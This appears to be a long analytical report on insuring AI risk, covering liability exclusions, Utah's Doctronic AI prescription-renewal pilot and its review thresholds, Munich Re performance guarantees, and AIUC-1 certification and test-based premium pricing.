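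Some insurers have written much broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's, titled "Artificial Intelligence Exclusion (Absolute)" according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), bars claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence." Independent Agent says it applies to use by any person or entity, so it can bar a claim even if the policyholder never used AI. Fenwick reports that several insurers have put similar absolute exclusions into policies covering directors, employment disputes and the management of benefit plans. It says practice varies more in insurance against professional and technology errors, where some insurers refuse to cover what AI produces and others add explicit cover for certain AI risks.

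CSIS points out that Berkley's wording lets the insurer invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved. This gives a patient's lawyer a reason to leave AI out of the complaint, however important it was, because a clinic without coverage may be unable to pay. Fenwick says that whether a policy covers a claim generally depends on how the plaintiff frames it, not on the technology involved. If lawyers on both sides prefer not to mention AI, insurers' claims files will show even less about how often it causes harm.

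### From filing to use

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, according to CSIS. The insurers include subsidiaries or affiliates of some of the largest insurance groups, such as Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. States have approved most such filings.

A state's approval of an AI exclusion allows the insurer to include it in policies but doesn't require it to, and isn't a judgment that AI is dangerous. AIG says it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. Many surplus lines policies don't appear in these filings, and Independent Agent reports that some surplus lines insurers were already excluding AI before the ISO forms took effect.

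Some evidence suggests that insurers have begun to use the standard forms. The insurance broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies should know*, says that CG 40 47 is starting to appear on general liability policies, and the trade article *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to implementing them. Neither source gives figures. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, made the boldest forecast, telling Independent Agent that 95 percent of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells specialist cover to businesses that have lost their ordinary cover for generative AI, so it had a commercial interest in predicting this.

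CSIS also relies on a table that probably makes the retreat look larger than it is. The table compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of insurance, and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded unless the client buys special cover. But most policies were never meant to cover most of these losses. Employment insurance, for example, doesn't normally pay for patent infringement, whether or not AI was involved. The Geneva Association adapted the table from a 2023 publication by the broker Aon, so it can't reflect exclusions that insurers introduced in 2026.

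There is little public evidence that malpractice insurers are withdrawing AI cover. The clearest statement from a large insurer comes from The Doctors Company, which says it has no AI exclusion. Doctors would still need to read their renewal documents, because Fenwick warns that insurers can remove AI cover by changing a definition or the basic policy form, without adding anything labeled as an AI exclusion.

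### Why insurers withdraw

Insurers often judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025. The table summarizes its reasoning and marks the three criteria that the study's summary, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), identifies as the most serious problems.

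| Criterion | What insurers want | Problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, in a fairly predictable way | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| **Maximum possible loss** | The worst case is affordable | Errors can spread widely or continue for a long time |
| **Average loss** | A typical loss is moderate | Misinformation or regulatory fines can be very expensive |
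| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | There is little data, and uses vary too much to pool easily |
| **Information asymmetry** | The insurer knows nearly as much as the client | Insurers struggle to verify how clients use and manage AI |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers losses and clients can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Clients can buy enough cover | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
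| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | AI can create harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | The law is clear and allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

CSIS gives two versions of these results. In its list of key judgments, it names loss frequency as one of the three outright failures and says AI is at risk on the other six criteria. In its fuller discussion, it names average loss instead, and counts five criteria under strain and one with little problem. The fuller discussion matches Jia and colleagues, so the list seems to contain a mistake. The difference matters because a shortage of claims may ease with time, as the Geneva Association expects losses to become frequent enough to estimate in the medium term. Waiting won't make the worst possible loss any smaller.

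The Association calls its grades subjective and a starting point for discussion, and for average loss they may reflect the breadth of the category, which combines different kinds of loss, more than anything about AI. To show how widely losses vary, CSIS lists a payment of 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot's mistake, a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic. It attributes all four to AI systems confidently producing false content, but criminals defrauded Arup with fake images of its executives, and Anthropic settled a copyright case.

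A malpractice insurer has a much easier job than a general liability insurer whose clients might use a chatbot for anything. It already knows roughly what a missed brain bleed costs, because radiologists have missed them for decades and the injury is the same whether a person or a program overlooks the bleed. The clinic's scan reader is also closer to what the Association calls traditional AI, which does a narrow task within set limits and meets the criteria relatively well. The insurer still doesn't know how often the software will be wrong, or whether it will be wrong at a hundred clinics at once. But having fewer unknowns may be part of the reason malpractice insurers have been slower to exclude AI.

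Insurers' own habits also contribute to the information asymmetry. The broker Lockton Re, which CSIS quotes, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers didn't model, underwrite or price AI risks. Insurers that don't ask can't know which clients test their software. But asking costs money, and a general liability insurer with thousands of small clients may find it cheaper to exclude AI than to investigate each client's use of it.

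The clients who most want cover may be the riskiest. In the Geneva Association's survey, firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious failures were more interested in insurance. Over 90 percent of all respondents said they would value cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. The Association cautions that this willingness to pay is surprisingly high, but it still advises insurers to start with small trial products instead of waiting for perfect data.

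### Does a blanket exclusion certify anything?

Suppose two clinics buy the same AI tool for reading scans. One tests it on 2,000 of its own old scans and still has a radiologist read every new one. The other turns it on and cuts its night staff. If their insurer excludes AI from both policies, patients cannot tell from the exclusion which clinic is safer.

An exclusion might still affect which clinics use the software, but the deciding factor would probably be wealth rather than care. Each clinic has to pay any claim over a missed bleed that its insurer excludes. A hospital chain with $200 million in reserves can survive a $1 million judgment, so it can keep using the scan reader even if it never tested it. A careful clinic with much smaller reserves may have to give up the software because one judgment could bankrupt it.

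The best argument for a blanket exclusion is that it avoids moral hazard, because a clinic that must pay for its own mistakes has more reason to test its software. But the exclusion has this effect only if the clinic knows about it and has enough money to lose. A small clinic that couldn't pay a $1 million judgment has less reason to worry about a $5 million one, and the injured patient may recover very little.

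A blanket exclusion may also make AI's safety harder to judge. If a clinic could lose its cover over any recorded use of AI, its managers have a reason not to record that a radiologist used it. The insurer will then receive fewer claims that mention AI and learn less from them, leaving it with no better basis for offering cover the following year. An insurer that covers AI on condition that clinics log every scan would gradually collect the information it lacks.

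The exclusion becomes more informative if careful clients can get it removed. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026), tells policyholders that AI exclusions are often broad but may be negotiable. If an insurer removes the exclusion only for clinics that can show test results and a sensible plan for reviewing scans, a policy without it starts to work as a certificate, like the anesthesia discounts that Massachusetts doctors got for agreeing to use monitors. But a large hospital chain can also get the exclusion removed by threatening to switch insurers. The final policy wouldn't show whether the insurer removed it because of the chain's testing or to keep its business.

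A narrower exclusion could sort clients by how they use AI, without negotiation. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover AI diagnoses that no doctor had reviewed, or tools that lack legally required FDA approval. A clinic would know exactly what it had to do to stay covered. The standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO) don't make these distinctions. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, fits on one page and removes coverage for injuries "arising out of" generative AI, with no exception for businesses that tested or supervised it.

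### Could insurers come to expect doctors to use AI?

So far insurers have mostly treated AI as something that might add to their losses, but a doctor who works without it might eventually be the worse risk. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time and doctors with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

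An insurer would want to know what happens when doctors use the system, which a comparison of AI alone with doctors alone can't show. Suppose that on the typical cases the doctor's mistakes and the system's are independent, and that the doctor accepts the system's answer half the time when they disagree. A doctor using the system would then be right in about 64 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for the doctor alone and 80 percent for the system alone. The benefit to the insurer would depend heavily on how willing doctors were to accept the system's answer over their own.

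Greater accuracy might not reduce claims at first, either. A doctor who ignored a correct answer from the system would leave a record that the patient's lawyer could use, as would a radiologist who wrongly overruled an AI scan reader. A doctor who never consulted the system would leave no such record. An insurer could therefore have a financial reason to discourage a tool that helps patients, at least until doctors learned when to trust it.

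Claims data could eventually show whether the tool pays for itself, but only a large insurer could find out quickly. If 1.8 percent of doctors are sued each year, as in the AMA's survey, an insurer would need about 12,000 doctors who used the system and 12,000 similar doctors who didn't to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-quarter drop in a year's claims. It would also have to wait for those claims to be filed. Many claims have nothing to do with diagnosis, so even a very good diagnostic system might not reduce the total by that much.

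Courts may force insurers to take a position on doctors' use of AI before the insurers have the data. Carolyn Conners, Beazley's head of health care, says it is an open question for organizations whether using AI, or failing to use it, could affect the legal standard of care. In the United States, that standard usually depends on expert testimony about what other doctors do. In 1974, however, Washington State's highest court held two eye doctors negligent for failing to give a woman in her early thirties a simple test for glaucoma, even though specialists didn't routinely test patients under 40. Few courts have followed that ruling, but if one took the same view of a cheap AI second opinion, an insurer would have an immediate reason to want its doctors to get one.

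English law would probably take longer to require AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that the *Bolam* test will still apply when clinicians use AI. Under this test, doctors are generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. A doctor who diagnoses patients without AI should therefore have a good defense as long as respectable colleagues still do the same and can give a logical reason for it.

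In anesthesia, the profession set its own standards first, and insurers then offered discounts. Insurers could similarly offer a discount to doctors who consult an approved diagnostic AI system and record their reasons when they disagree with it. They would need stronger evidence before refusing to insure doctors who don't. For now, malpractice insurers' published advice instead cautions doctors against deferring to AI. Richard Anderson, who heads The Doctors Company, warned in September 2026 that doctors who follow AI against their own judgment and the standard of care could expose themselves to liability.

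## Doctronic in Utah: an AI system with its own malpractice policy

Doctronic, a company whose AI system answers health questions online, says it has malpractice insurance for the AI itself. According to Marketplace, the company calls the policy the first of its kind. Since January 2026, Utah has let the system renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines in a pilot that could eventually stop requiring a doctor to approve each renewal.

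If an insurer examined the system carefully before agreeing to pay for its mistakes, the policy would come close to a certificate of fitness. But very little about the policy is public. The main documents Utah has published on the pilot don't name the insurer or give the policy's limit, price or conditions. A patient therefore can't tell whether the insurer tested the AI or priced Doctronic like any other online medical practice.

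### What Utah approved

Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is a 12-month contract that Doctronic and two state agencies signed in October 2025. State law normally lets only licensed professionals renew prescriptions, so Utah's licensing division promised not to penalize Doctronic for using AI to renew them, as long as the company followed the agreed procedure. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI renewals either, but the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

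Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, explains why a state might let AI renew prescriptions. Many patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor, and doctors who renew prescriptions by email are not paid for that work.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and lab tests, and decides whether to renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A doctor takes over if the case is complicated or the information conflicts, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for one.

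The agreement has doctors check the AI's work in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterward.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum scores for the AI. The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic must now complete 250 renewals within each group of medicines before that group can move to the second phase.

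### Who has to be insured

The signed agreement requires Doctronic to have the "financial resources" to use its AI responsibly, but it doesn't mention insurance. The office's FAQ now says that companies in the program must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or self-insure before they enroll any patients. The state may have added this requirement later, since the agreement lets it prescribe further safeguards. But the FAQ's list of changes to Doctronic's contract includes none about insurance.

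Even the newer rule doesn't require an insurer's approval. A company can self-insure, which means paying claims out of its own money, so one that every insurer had refused could still take part. The FAQ also sets no minimum for the policy limit or the company's reserves. Garfield, the English law firm that works mainly through AI, did not have the option to self-insure.

The rule also has no provision for what happens after a pilot ends. A patient harmed in 2026 might not sue until 2028. If Doctronic's policy is claims-made, it would cover that claim only if the company had kept renewing it or had bought tail cover. Otherwise, the patient would have to rely on the company being able to pay.

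A patient could sue Doctronic or the human doctor under whose license the prescription is issued. The agreement protects that doctor from professional discipline merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient, but it expressly preserves patients' right to sue. A doctor named on thousands of renewals may therefore worry more about lawsuits than about the licensing division, and the doctor's own malpractice insurer has as much reason as Doctronic's to ask how the AI works.

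Doctronic's user terms made it harder to tell what its insurer had agreed to cover. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reports that the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice." They also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. If a court had enforced these terms, an injured patient would have recovered almost nothing from the first malpractice policy for an AI.

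Courts often refuse to enforce such waivers in medical care, but an insurer could still have considered them when setting its price. In May 2026 the office proposed removing the waiver and the cap for renewals in the pilot, and it now states in its FAQ that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The insurer's risk may therefore have risen partway through the year for reasons unrelated to how well the AI worked. The risk is also uncertain because, as Michelle Mello has observed, courts haven't settled when an AI developer is liable.

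### What a run of clean reviews can prove

The staged reviews could give an underwriter better evidence than a new doctor's claims history, because reviewers can find mistakes that never lead to a lawsuit. The reviews also show how many renewals the AI handled, whereas anesthesiologists couldn't tell from insurers' files how many anesthetics had been given. But even a perfect result in the first two phases wouldn't rule out a substantial rate of serious errors.

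If the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of renewals, independently each time, the chance of finding no serious errors in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. An AI with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of that result.

The table applies this bound to 100,000 renewals. Its estimate of the cost of claims assumes that one serious error in ten injures the patient, that 1.5 percent of injured patients sue, as in the Harvard study of New York hospitals, and that each claim costs $500,000. The one-in-ten and $500,000 figures are invented.

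| Reviews with no serious error | Upper bound on error rate | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals | Expected cost of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2 percent | 1,200 | $900,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24 percent | 240 | $180,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 10 | $7,500 |

After 1,250 clean reviews, the AI could still be injuring 24 patients in every 100,000 renewals. On these assumptions, that would cost the insurer only $1.80 per renewal, because few injured patients sue. An insurer could comfortably cover a system with that injury rate, even though a medical board might want to shut it down. The insurer can also cap its losses with a low policy limit, so it could reasonably sell a policy before doctors have reviewed any cases.

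Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews that find no errors. Once doctors check only 5 to 10 percent of renewals, reaching that total would take about 290,000 to 575,000 more renewals.

The bound is also an average across very different drugs. The original list of 192 medicines included five that prevent blood clots, where a mistake can cause a stroke or dangerous bleeding. If patients had asked for every drug equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 renewals would have been for one of these five. Seven renewals without an error can't rule out an error rate of one in three. The state now counts 250 renewals within each group of medicines, which is an improvement, although aspirin could still make up most of the renewals in the clot-prevention group.

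The calculation also assumes that the AI stays the same. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic promises regular updates to the system's clinical guidelines and safety settings. The agreement doesn't require the company to repeat the 250 reviews after an update. An insurer could add that condition, and perhaps has, but no public document shows it.

### Why agreement with doctors isn't the same as safety

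The pilot's central measure is how often reviewing doctors agree with the AI, but a doctor can agree with a harmful decision. Suppose a patient taking the diabetes drug metformin has unknowingly developed kidney disease. The pharmacy record looks normal and the patient reports no problems. The AI renews the drug, a doctor looking at the same information approves, and the case counts as a success.

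The office acknowledges most of this problem in its memo. It explains that pharmacy records lack test results and doctors' notes, which matter most for chronic diseases, the kind the pilot treats. The office still decided not to require access to patients' full medical records. It argued that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that Utah pharmacists can already supply emergency refills without a doctor's authorization. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and ask those who decline why.

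The office also argued that the approved list already excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring. That is hard to accept, because the list includes metformin and several statins, and the same memo gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of useful information in a full record.

Disagreement between the AI and a doctor isn't always a sign of danger. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cites a study of 500 urgent care visits, co-written by the company's chief executive. The AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1 percent of those cases.

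An underwriter would therefore want separate counts for the two kinds of disagreement. If the AI refuses a renewal that a doctor would have approved, the patient may only have to wait for the doctor, but if it approves one that a doctor would have refused, the patient may take a harmful drug. Doctronic's monthly reports to the state must give separate agreement rates for approvals and denials, so the state should have the numbers an insurer needs.

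### The first results and the medical board's objections

After about three months, the state reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents. On its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says Doctronic analyzed the cases in which doctors disagreed with the AI and rated the risk from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk." Doctors were still approving every renewal, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

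These results are encouraging, but an insurer can't learn much about claims from them. A doctor who corrects a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy prevents the injury that might have led to a lawsuit. During this phase, the "AI malpractice policy" covered something quite close to an ordinary online practice with a doctor in charge.

Outside testers also tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances. An underwriter would need to see the testers' report even if reviews of ordinary patients found no problems, because someone trying to manipulate the system will look for the rare inputs that make it fail, and those reviews would probably miss them.

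In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, since the dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with the one being refilled.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that doctors were still approving each renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory, and complained that the letter, which 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, hadn't come out of a public meeting. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board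 to press for strong safeguards.

The state's answer was reasonable for the first phase, but it depends on doctors' approval, which the later phases remove. The board's objection is mainly about those phases.

The criticism led to changes. In its May memo, the office proposed conditions like those a careful malpractice insurer might impose. Patients taking certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current lab results on file. The system would no longer renew short courses of steroids by itself. The office also recommended dropping flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and has since removed it along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. According to the memo, members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns about several of these drugs. Doctronic's insurer may have privately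 asked for similar protections, but the state set all the conditions that are public.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's undated slides for the medical board, gives a later summary without percentages. Doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another, and the system generally erred on the side of caution. That caution should suit an insurer, because a patient who goes without blood pressure pills after the AI refuses a refill is unlikely to sue. But going without the pills may harm the patient. The state's memo cites an estimate that patients' failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year.

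The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. The signed text allows one extension of up to a year, while the office's FAQ says the state may grant up to two. In late November the FAQ still said that any continuation was up to the office, but not what the office had decided or whether any group of medicines had reached the second phase. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, Doctronic must send the state a final report covering any harm to users and any lawsuits. The report should interest insurers, but most malpractice claims take longer than 12 months to appear.

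### Stricter numbers for later pilots

Utah's second prescription pilot, with Legion Health, has the numerical thresholds that Doctronic's agreement lacks. Legion's AI renews psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants, for stable patients. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out and must agree with the AI in more than 98 percent of them, which allows up to four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 afterward and must agree in more than 99 percent, which allows up to nine.

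An AI that doctors would disagree with 3 percent of the time has about a one in eight chance of passing the first threshold by luck. It would almost certainly fail the second test, but by then pharmacies would have received the prescriptions. Neither threshold distinguishes a needless refusal from a dangerous approval, so an insurer could learn more from the few disagreements than from the overall score.

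*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah approved three more pilots in October 2026, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, Nolla Health's system will diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels for it, and Expect Fitness will offer physical therapy assessments and exercises. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health.

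Nolla must reach at least 95 percent agreement, a lower bar than Legion's, even though its AI starts new treatments. The lower bar makes sense because doctors probably disagree more often about how to treat acne than about whether to continue an antidepressant, and a wrong acne cream is seldom dangerous. Nolla also needs two doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage, and it can't advance if its AI has missed a single *hard stop*, a rule that blocks treatment for certain patients, such as those who are pregnant. The number of missed hard stops is probably more useful to an insurer than the agreement rate, because those cases are the most likely to end in a serious claim.

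The state now plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals, and according to the FAQ, independent auditors review the AI systems' decision logs. If insurers could see these results, they would have evidence that didn't depend on the company's own account. Insurers may soon have much more to assess, since the state's slides mention about 40 new pilot proposals. Mello told Marketplace that most of Doctronic's medicines are low risk but warned about "scope creep," in which approval of one use of AI quickly leads to many others.

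The slides also outline four ways that Utah might regulate medical AI permanently. One resembles a doctor's license. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, and the state would then monitor a "digital residency." The others are supervision by doctors, structured clinical trials and monitoring throughout a system's life. None of the four gives insurers a formal role.

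## AI products insured after technical testing

Some insurers now test an AI product before covering it, or rely on a specialist firm's tests. Insurers can use the results to set a premium even if nobody has ever made a claim over the product, and the results are harder to fudge than answers on a questionnaire.

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, launched a policy called aiSure at the end of 2018, but it attracted few buyers, according to *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022). By 2021, Munich Re had enough business to form a dedicated AI insurance team.

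### Paying when a model misses its target

Before selling an aiSure policy, Munich Re evaluates the model and agrees on a target with the client, such as a maximum error rate. CSIS explains that the policy pays if the model misses the target in use. A developer can use the money to compensate its customers under a performance guarantee. Nobody has to sue or show that anyone was careless. Munich Re says this kind of insurance suits errors that are frequent but cost little individually.

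MKIII, a start-up with 11 employees, sells US credit unions and community banks an insured tool that screens mortgage applicants. According to a Munich Re case study, the model uses more than 4,000 variables per borrower and was trained on over 5 million loan records. According to Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?*, the insurance pays if borrowers default more often than the model predicted because of "excess errors" by the tool. It doesn't cover defaults caused by higher interest rates, a shrinking economy or rule changes.

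Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model predicts 2 percent of the borrowers it accepts will default. A lender makes 1,000 loans, and the policy pays $50,000 for each default beyond the thirtieth. If the prediction is right, the lender should see about 20 defaults, with about a 1 percent chance of more than 30. If the true rate is 4 percent, the lender should see about 40, and the insurer will owe roughly $500,000.

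Now suppose the insurer's tests leave a 5 percent chance that the true rate is 4 percent. The insurer should then expect to pay about $27,000, all but about $1,000 of it because the tests might be wrong. With a target like this, most of the insurer's risk comes from its own evaluation, so it has a strong reason to do the evaluation well.

Deciding what caused the extra defaults may be harder. If the model predicted 20 defaults and 45 borrowers default during a recession, the insurer could look at similar loans that other lenders approved without MKIII's tool. If defaults on those loans doubled, the recession probably explains about 20 of the 25 extra defaults.

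This arrangement has a large advantage over malpractice insurance because an insurer that pays for measured errors has a financial stake in nearly all of them. A loan default appears in the lender's records whether or not anyone complains, while most patients injured by negligence never file a claim.

But the insurer cares only about the errors that the policy counts. If MKIII's tool turns away a reliable borrower, that person can't default on the loan, so the insurer pays nothing. A tool that rejected half of all good applicants could still have an excellent claims record. Similarly, the developer of the clinic's scan reader could insure a target for missed bleeds even if the software constantly raised false alarms.

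The policy also doesn't certify that a model's error rate is low. Michael von Gablenz, an AI specialist at Munich Re, said the company was comfortable with "a broad range of error rates, from very low to high," which it would reflect in the premium. A scan reader that misses 20 percent of bleeds might therefore get cover as easily as one that misses 2 percent, as long as its developer discloses that rate. To judge a model's accuracy, a clinic would need to see the target as well as the certificate of insurance.

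Targets also differ between policies. Mixides (2026) reports in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* that Mosaic, a specialist insurer, sells a policy with aiSure that pays developers up to €15 million. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, told The Royal Gazette that the threshold depends on the model and on what the developer has promised its customer.

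MKIII's customers seem to buy the insurance mainly for financial reasons. Its co-founder, Bryan Adler, said the main value was "capital relief," meaning that lenders can hold less money in reserve against their loans. MKIII says lenders have together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions in cover. That suggests a price of roughly a tenth of the maximum payout, though the figures are so rounded that the true share could be much higher or lower.

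Munich Re also describes a case closer to professional liability, in which a regional bank wants to replace human property valuers with its own AI models. Munich Re reviews the models and pays for the bank's losses if the AI makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made." This brings back some of the uncertainty of a negligence case, because somebody has to decide what a competent valuer would have done.

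Armilla, an AI insurance start-up, evaluated MKIII's software and helped MKIII obtain cover from reinsurers. Armilla's assessments examine a model's training data, how the developer tested it and how customers will use it, according to Armilla AI's *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape* (2025). The company also sells liability insurance for AI errors, backed by insurers in the Lloyd's market. In January 2026, it raised the limit to $25 million per organization (Armilla AI, 2026).

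### AIUC's standard, tests and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with plans to offer standards, audits and liability cover for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, mainly concerns agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

The standard contains more than 50 controls, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. They cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Some are optional. Aguardic, a software vendor, says that all seven data and privacy requirements are mandatory, but only some of the nine security requirements are. The security requirements include having outsiders attack the system and preventing the agent from taking unauthorized actions.

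AIUC-1 is more specific than its rivals. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards deal with *hallucinations*, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact:

| Standard | Publisher | What it says about hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Doesn't mention them, but companies must document how they check their systems |
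| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government standards agency | Recommends ways to measure and reduce them, but is voluntary |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Has a general control for invalid outputs |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Prescribes safeguards, such as showing users the sources, and requires the agent to pass tests |

A company that wants the certificate chooses an auditor accredited by AIUC. The auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Intercom's customer service agent, Fin, indicates that companies fix the weaknesses testing reveals before they receive the certificate. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, and the audit is annual.

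ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories and that certification made insurance available for agents its customers deploy. According to its announcement, the insurance can cover cases where an agent gives a customer incorrect information. Intercom has also announced its certification. CSIS puts AIUC's highest limit at $50 million per client, 50 times the usual $1 million per claim on a doctor's malpractice policy. Trout and colleagues consider even $50 million far too little for the largest companies, and describe current AI policies as expensive and often narrow.

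Neither ElevenLabs nor Intercom sells a product that mainly does a doctor's or lawyer's job, although a clinic could use a voice agent to answer patients' calls. AIUC-1 would suit that agent much better than it would suit the AI that reads the clinic's scans. A performance guarantee suits the scan-reading AI because it does one job and the insurer can measure its error rate.

Companies advertise when they pass and have no reason to announce failures. Without a published pass rate, a clinic can't tell whether AIUC rejects many weak products or certifies nearly every company willing to keep fixing problems. In the second case, the certificate would still have value, since fixing problems is part of its purpose, but it would be less useful for choosing between two suppliers.

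### Turning test results into a premium

The blueprint that Trout and colleagues published in July 2026 sets out the fullest public method for pricing AI agents from tests. Trout led the work, and three of the other authors also work for AIUC. The other contributors include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, who don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. The formula is:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × correlation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

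*Severity* is what an incident costs. An insurer can often estimate it from human mistakes, because a wrong dose does the same harm whether a person or a program writes it down. Insurers can also use *red teaming*, in which testers try to make the system fail, to see how bad a failure could be.

*Probability* comes from tests that imitate ordinary use, and *exposure* is how much the client uses the system. The *system* factor adjusts the price for the product's design and safeguards, and the *sector* factor adjusts it for the kind of business using the product. The *correlation* factor adds a charge for the chance that one fault causes losses at many clients at once.

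Suppose a chain of clinics wants to insure an AI agent that answers patients' messages. All the values in this example are invented:

| Step | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a year | 200,000 | 200,000 messages |
| Harmful errors found in tests | 1 in 10,000 | 20 errors |
| Errors that lead to a claim | 1 in 100 | 0.2 claims |
| Cost of a claim | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| A nurse checks messages about drugs | × 0.8 | $16,000 |
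| Health care | × 1.5 | $24,000 |
| Correlated losses | × 1.25 | $30,000 |
| Profit margin of 20 percent | ÷ 0.8 | $37,500 |

A price built this way changes with the error rate and the number of messages, which have little effect on a malpractice premium. If patients send twice as many messages, the clinics pay $75,000, even if their revenue hasn't changed. If the developer halves the error rate, the clinics pay $18,750. Schwarcz and Wolff found this kind of reward for safety lacking in cyber insurance.

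The third row, the share of errors that lead to a claim, is the least reliable number. Testing can measure how often the agent gives a dangerous answer, but not how many patients will follow the answer, get hurt, discover why and sue. If one error in 50 leads to a claim instead of one in 100, the correct premium doubles. Insurers could use a figure from malpractice research, but patients may be more likely to sue over a chatbot than over their own doctor, or less likely if they never learn that a chatbot was involved.

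The second row requires extensive testing. By the calculation used for Doctronic's clean reviews, it takes about 30,000 tests without a harmful error to show that the rate of such errors is below 1 in 10,000. Even if ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests had all been clean and had resembled ordinary conversations, they could have ruled out only rates above roughly 1 in 2,000. An AI agent can answer 30,000 test messages far faster than doctors can review 30,000 prescriptions, but someone still has to judge the answers.

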